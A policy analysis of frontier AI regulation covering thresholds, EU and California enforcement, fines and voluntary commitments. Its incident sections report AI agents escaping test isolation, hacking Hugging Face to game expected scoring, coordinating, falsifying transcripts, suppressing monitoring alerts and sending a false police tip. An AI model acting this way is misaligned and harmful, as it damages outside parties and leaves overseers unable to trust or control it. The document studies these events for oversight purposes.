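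Later modification causes a similar problem. California adds a developer's own later training to the compute total. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's responsibilities if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the San Francisco model, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but someone could remove the model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that.

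The best defence of a compute threshold is that it should only be used to decide which models get a closer look. This defence works well for the EU, where the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, though it describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary. The defence works less well for California, where a model below the threshold gets no closer look under the law, however capable it is.

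### Revenue, capability and use

Revenue thresholds protect small companies from costs that large ones can easily afford. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 1% of the San Francisco company's revenue but only 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger, particularly for open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. A start-up can also spend investors' billions on training before it has many customers. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can develop frontier models for months before the main duties apply. Revenue thresholds also exempt some of the firms that should be regulated first under Shavell's argument, since a small firm can't pay for a large disaster. A better rule would give small developers simpler paperwork, or help with testing,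 but still require them to test dangerous models.

Capability is the criterion closest to what people fear. If the San Francisco model were excellent at hacking, a capability threshold would cover it despite its modest compute and revenue. But someone has to test the model well, and the developer usually decides how. Under the June executive order, the government assesses a model only if its developer asks.

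Brundage and colleagues use a relative threshold, which covers models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It moves with the field, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does. But a model that can attack a hospital is still dangerous after a better one comes out, so a relative threshold must be combined with a fixed list of dangerous abilities.

Triggers based on use work well when a system's use is known. A biased hiring tool can hurt applicants whether its model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or a thousandth of that, and the EU's high-risk rules cover both cases. Use-based triggers don't help with a model that has no declared purpose, or one that nobody outside the company uses yet.

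### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model using software tools to do a task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

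Two researchers from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up for themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

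Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but believed the scoring software would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could get around the check they expected.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A flawed test can therefore cause dangerous behaviour as well as a misleading score, which is a good reason for auditors to examine the tasks themselves.

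People also missed warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, an OpenAI team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI shut down the affected service on July 5, after an outage, and resumed hacking tests two days later. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems.

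OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that finding bad behaviour in one transcript afterwards is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. OpenAI checked its monitor when it already knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have faced. Still, OpenAI could have turned on monitoring for these tests beforehand.

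The outside investigation had limits too. The investigators spent six days on site, focused on one week in July, and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so an auditor who trusts such records could miss something important.

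### Anthropic's October 2026 report

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company initially found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a larger set of less serious actions from evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and others that obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to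 break into government websites*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also meddled with government websites.

Some of Claude's actions involved real government forms. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites a State Department official as saying that a test model submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

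Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the cases it has described. The false tip still matters for judging coverage because it came from Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which needed no unusual ability to fill in a form. A capability threshold designed for biological weapons or advanced hacking would not have caught this behaviour, but blocking live websites during the test would have prevented it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

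### Did any rule reach these models before release?

The EU's rules may not have covered OpenAI's research model. Küsters points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replies in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI did have to secure it and report serious incidents.

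Both points are probably right, so OpenAI's duty to report could depend on which model did what, even though the agents worked together and Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them about their incidents, according to Foo (2026), but the briefings don't show whether either company was required to report.

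California's law is the clearest on internal use. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's incident form to include a question about whether internal use was involved. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly, covering only deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophic harm that has occurred, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. The July agents may fit the last category, because some falsified records. A false police tip almost certainly doesn't fit any of them. California has since sued OpenAI over the July incident.

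Much of what California learns about internal use also depends on the developer's own assessment. OpenAI had underestimated its research model, so even an honest summary of the model's risks could have falsely reassured the state. OpenAI's safety framework had the same weakness, because its strictest rules for models in development applied only to those the company had rated Critical.

The White House accord came two months after the July incident, too late to apply to it. Its voluntary controls start at the right stage, during training, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that they include measures to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after Anthropic's October report, the administration said AI companies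 must notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. UA.News notes that the announcement named no penalties and no way of monitoring compliance.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, could easily repeat the gap. It cites the incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which seems to exclude the incident.

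Such exceptions exist because testers have to let models attempt dangerous things, and a developer that had to report every attempt would overwhelm officials with reports or run fewer tests. A sensible rule would exempt contained misbehaviour but require a report whenever a test affects someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, needed a warning as much as if the agents had belonged to a paying customer. Küsters notes that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

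### Risks that few checks reach

Some harms grow too slowly for any test before release to detect. The World Internet Conference includes effects on employment, education and people's thinking among these harms. It recommends long-term monitoring, with early adjustments to training, teaching and support for people changing jobs. This is more realistic than asking a developer to prove in advance that its model won't weaken students' writing over ten years. But monitoring requires somebody to collect the data and be able to act on them, and release rules don't provide for either.

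The hiring tool shows how harm can build up even if every product passes its test. Suppose ten employers each reject 80% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant who applies to all ten has about an 11% chance of ten rejections (0.8¹⁰). If all ten use tools built on the San Francisco model and always reach the same decision about an applicant, the chance is 80%. Each employer is equally strict in both cases, and a bias audit of any one tool might look the same. Real tools would fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where would require comparing results across employers.

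**Interaction among agents.** In the July incident, one agent recognized that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. If OpenAI had tested the first agent alone, it might have seen only the pause. Other agents refused to join, so one agent's behaviour didn't represent that of all 1,200.

Developers can test groups of their own agents, and OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions from others. But developers can't easily test how their agents interact with a rival's. Twenty widely used agents form 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2), before counting larger groups or new versions. Government institutes could run some of these tests, since they work with several developers, but they would have to choose a small sample of combinations.

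**Unforeseen uses.** Anthropic's instructions barred Haiku from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms, presumably because nobody had thought of a police tip line. The EU requires companies to consider foreseeable misuse, which encourages them to look further but can't ensure that they anticipate every use.

The World Internet Conference recommends that people remain able to take over from a system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. It also suggests reassessing a system when its use expands substantially or enters a high-impact setting. Both measures would work for the Berlin firm, which could withdraw its hiring tool or retest it before selling it to banks. The San Francisco company couldn't withdraw the published weights, and might not know that anyone had built a hiring tool with them.

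### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how many governments could apply any of these approaches. It used public information to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators, and counted a country as having "relatively stable arrangements" if it reached one of the top two tiers.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements (of 24) |
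|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and deployment control | 5 |

Governments seem much better at writing standards than at controlling how companies deploy AI. This is plausible because a ministry can publish a standard without being able to test a model. But the survey measures what researchers could find in public, so scores might be too low for countries with effective but unpublished controls and too high for countries with strong policies that nobody follows. The indicator for deployment control also combines several abilities, so a low rating doesn't show which one is missing.

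The sample includes 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and only three poorer ones, so the results can't be generalized to the rest of the world. The World Internet Conference also warns against treating the results as a ranking.

Countries without their own controls still get some protection from those that have them, because a developer that fixes a model to satisfy the EU will often sell the fixed version elsewhere. But they can't count on hearing about incidents, since only seven of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders.

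## What happens when a developer does not comply?

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in yearly turnover skips a month of required safety tests because a rival is about to launch a similar model. Someone has to notice and prove the violation, possibly with records the company controls. The penalty has to exceed what the company gained by skipping the tests. If the untested model turns out to be dangerous, someone needs the power to take it off the market, because a fine alone would leave it in use.

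| Approach | Who could detect a breach | How they could prove it | Penalty | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Staff, or outsiders who compare promises with published results | The company's own records | None, unless another law applies | Only the company |
| Testing by agreement with a government institute | The institute, for models it receives | Its own test results | None | None |
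| Outside audits, including those under the White House accord | The auditor | Records that the company agrees to show, or that a law requires it to show | None, unless a law or contract sets one | None |
| EU rules for the most capable models | AI Office, whistleblowers, firms that build on the model | Compulsory documents and access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
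| California's S.B. 53 | The public, the state, protected whistleblowers | Comparing the company's conduct with its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the law itself |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public, the state regulator | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Court order |
| China's filing system | Regulators, before launch and in campaigns against unfiled services | Test results that the company submits | Depends on the severity of the effects | Yes, for public services |
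| US medical-device review | The FDA, before sale | The company has to supply the evidence | Fines or seizure | Refusal |

Noncompliance is easiest to detect and prove where a company needs permission to sell its product, because the company must first give the authority its evidence. Elsewhere, the authority has to find the problem itself, usually starting with whatever the company has chosen to write down.

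### When does breaking a rule pay?

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company gains by breaking a rule when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalize it, and *F* is the fine. A company with $30 billion in turnover takes in about $2.5 billion a month. If releasing the new model a month early raises that month's sales by 5%, skipping the tests gains it $125 million.

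The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models depends on their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The limit is higher, at 7% of turnover, for AI practices that the EU bans, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The two American laws use fixed amounts, which Gluck compares. The last column below assumes a 20% chance of being caught.

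| Rule broken once | Maximum fine for this company | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | $900 million | $180 million |
| EU ban on certain AI practices | $2.1 billion | $420 million |
| California's S.B. 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |

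The EU's maximum fine is high enough that skipping the tests isn't worth the risk. California's is too low, because even a certain fine of $1 million is tiny next to the $125 million at stake. The state would have to prove well over a hundred separate violations for the fines to exceed that amount. New York adds a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register, about what this company takes in every second.

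Nobody has measured how likely frontier developers are to be caught. The nearest evidence is from New York City's hiring law. The city found one violation among 32 companies, and state auditors later found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the city caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the expected EU fine would be about $53 million, and a developer would save money by skipping the tests. Frontier developers are few and well known, so authorities should catch a larger share of violations involving public releases, though perhaps not those involving internal use.

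The table also treats the maximum fine as the usual one. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or increase the fine. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of turnover for Google's parent company at more than €9 billion, so the Google fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. A fine at that share of turnover would lower the expected penalty in the example from $180 million to less than $18 million.

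A fine may not be the company's largest loss. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, an order to withdraw all its models there would cost it about $500 million a month. It could also lose customers and face lawsuits.

Companies also break rules without weighing the consequences. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the July break-in at Hugging Face and misjudged them. A larger fine can't deter managers from a breach they don't know about, though it gives them a reason to look for one. The formula is also of little use for the worst harms, because no fine could undo a catastrophe, even though the authorities would surely notice it.

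A company can lower the chance of detection by hiding evidence. Under Article 101, ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine, 3%, as breaking the main rules. This is sensible, because if the maximum were lower, a company with something serious to hide could save money by refusing to answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignored requests and refused access, but the article contains no such limit.

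### The EU's first months of enforcement

The EU has the strongest powers of any authority enforcing a frontier AI law in Europe or the United States, but it has had them only since August 2, 2026. For the year before that, developers had duties that the Commission couldn't enforce. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them instead, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as still its first choice. The Commission plans to use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient.

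The Commission used one of its powers within a month, by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the requests to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29. The later date can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by August 26, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, also told Euractiv that the Commission had first used its powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). August 29 was a Saturday, and the date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

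More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later said that around ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, and around 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

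The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, what independent evaluations they arrange, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. This was useful because the EU's code of practice lets developers skip outside evaluators in some cases, and a company that has read the guidance will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know what a proper evaluation involved.

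The AI Office headed each letter "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request for some kinds of AI system. But the European Commission's *Article 91* says that developers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information, and they remain responsible for its accuracy even if their lawyers send the reply.

The Commission may struggle to check the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is between three and four people for each of the ten or so developers that got safety questions, and each developer may have several models. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff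 members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two figures for specialists may differ because of their dates or ways of counting, but both are small. Forkast reports that the office is recruiting 40 more people, including lawyers and technology specialists, which would bring its total to about 165. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

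The office will get some help from outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. It also announces a secure tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations. A good tip from an engineer could be more useful to a small office than months of reading documents.

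### From a question to a recall

If a developer's answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can go further:

1. **Evaluate the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information a developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the scientific panel can be the trigger. The AI Office first has to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.
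2. **Require changes.** If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. A developer can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.
3. **Remove the model.** The Commission can require the developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
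4. **Impose a fine.** The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply.

The European Commission's rules for evaluations give officials much more access than government institutes get by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their work, so that it can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

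Some of this will be hard to use. An official who receives a model's weights needs somewhere secure to run them, and a thief could target that place too. Etailment reports that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September. The Commission also has to find independent experts, and when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all now have arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The regulation doesn't exclude them automatically, but many of the people best able to evaluate a frontier model will have to explain their ties to developers.

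In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach. The Commission can therefore act before a harmful release rather than only punish it afterward, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

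The Commission can use this power in time only if it knows about the danger. It should already have the developer's notification and safety framework, but the full report on the model can arrive on the day of release or up to 15 business days later. The Commission might not learn about the skipped tests in the example until then. A whistleblower could alert it earlier, or the AI Office could ask for test results during training.

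Fines will take longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. This prevents a developer from avoiding a fine by stalling, but it may have replaced the model many times before it pays.

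Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office moves at a similar pace, the first fine for a frontier developer is unlikely before late 2027. There is no public sign yet that the office has gone beyond requests to compel an evaluation or order a developer to restrict a model.

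### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first large American test of enforcement came on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July incident and others like it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

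The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of these incidents weren't attacks on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the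 public* (2026), Bonta's office complains that OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions.

A lawsuit based on a company's own disclosures could make other companies more reluctant to disclose. A sensible compromise would be to reduce penalties for problems that a company reports promptly and fixes, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

California has sued OpenAI, seeking a court order that would require monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The suit names the OpenAI foundation and company as defendants and could add up to 100 others.

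The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation:

| If the court counted | Violations | Penalty for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each of a million people who relied on a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

These figures are illustrations, and no court has ruled on any part of the case. Even the middle figure would be trivial for OpenAI, so the court order and the claim on its profits are probably more serious threats.

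OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, cited the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since Anthropic's models also gained access to other organisations' systems. But similar problems at other companies don't excuse OpenAI, and hundreds of its agents took part in a single attack after its staff had seen warnings.

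### Why not use the law on frontier AI?

California based its case on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI, even though it already had a law written for frontier AI, S.B. 53. None of the news accounts above describes a separate claim under S.B. 53. That law could still play a part in the case, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

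The difference in remedies is one likely explanation. According to Gluck's comparison, S.B. 53 lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty, while New York's RAISE Act also allows a court order. If California wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, it would have to rely on another law. S.B. 53 would allow larger fines per violation, up to $80 million in total if each of the 80 incidents violated it. But losing control of an agent doesn't by itself violate S.B. 53. The state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own published framework, failed to report an incident that meets the law's narrow definition, or breached some other duty in the law.

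The nuisance claim raises the question of how careful a developer has to be, which S.B. 53 leaves open. If the case reaches a judgment, a court may have to decide how much monitoring a dangerous test needs, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. Such a ruling could give California something close to a general duty of care without a vote in the legislature.

However, general laws are a poor substitute for a good specific one. Public-nuisance law doesn't specify how a developer should isolate a hacking test. The court will also judge OpenAI's conduct after the damage, and could take years. New York's law will let the attorney general ask for a court order when a company breaks its framework. That seems a better design, and California could add the same power to S.B. 53.

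A state also has to be willing to enforce its laws. In 2026, AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued, but a smaller state or country that depended as heavily on one developer might decide not to.

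### What can give a voluntary promise force?

The White House accord and most safety frameworks have no penalties of their own. Other pressures can still make a promise costly to break.

**Consumer law** is the strongest of these. A company doesn't have to promise anything about safety, but a state can treat a claim that turns out to be false as deception. California is using this route. Florida used it earlier, on June 1, 2026, when it sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law and several other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also named Sam Altman personally, which may get an executive's attention faster than a fine on the company. Fifteen states have jointly demanded more information about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's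 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

A signatory of the accord would take a legal risk under consumer law if it falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. But consumer law also gives developers a reason to word their claims vaguely, much as S.B. 53 does, because a claim such as "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove.

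**Whistleblowers** can reveal breaches that outsiders would not see, such as a developer skipping a test before internal use. Under S.B. 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee sues, the burden of proof can fall on the company.

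These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who sees that another team has faked a test result may have to rely on more general laws. There is little evidence yet on whether people use the law, but the attorney general must publish reports on what whistleblowers disclose, which should eventually show this.

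**Government purchasing** can work quickly because a customer can stop buying without first proving a breach in court. Federal agencies must already stop using high-impact AI that fails the White House's testing requirements, unless an official grants a waiver. An agency could similarly refuse to buy from a developer that hadn't completed its audit under the accord. But the buyer decides which behavior to reward. In the clearest case so far, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which punished the company for keeping its limits on autonomous weapons.

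**Insurers** can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover, and outside testing would lower the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected payout would fall by $10 million, so it could offer a discount of up to about that much. That would pay for many audits, but it is far less than the $125 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping a month of tests. Insurance therefore seems better at encouraging routine precautions than at delaying an important release. There is no public case of an insurer making a frontier developer hold back a model.

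**Investors** have more money at stake, but they share in the profits of an early release as well as the losses if it goes wrong. When Anthropic postponed a training stage shortly after its stock-market debut in November, its chief executive called the delay a safety precaution, and there is no sign that shareholders asked for it. A listing adds one legal pressure, because shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important to its value. A false claim about safety tests could be grounds for such a suit, especially if the share price fell when the truth came out.
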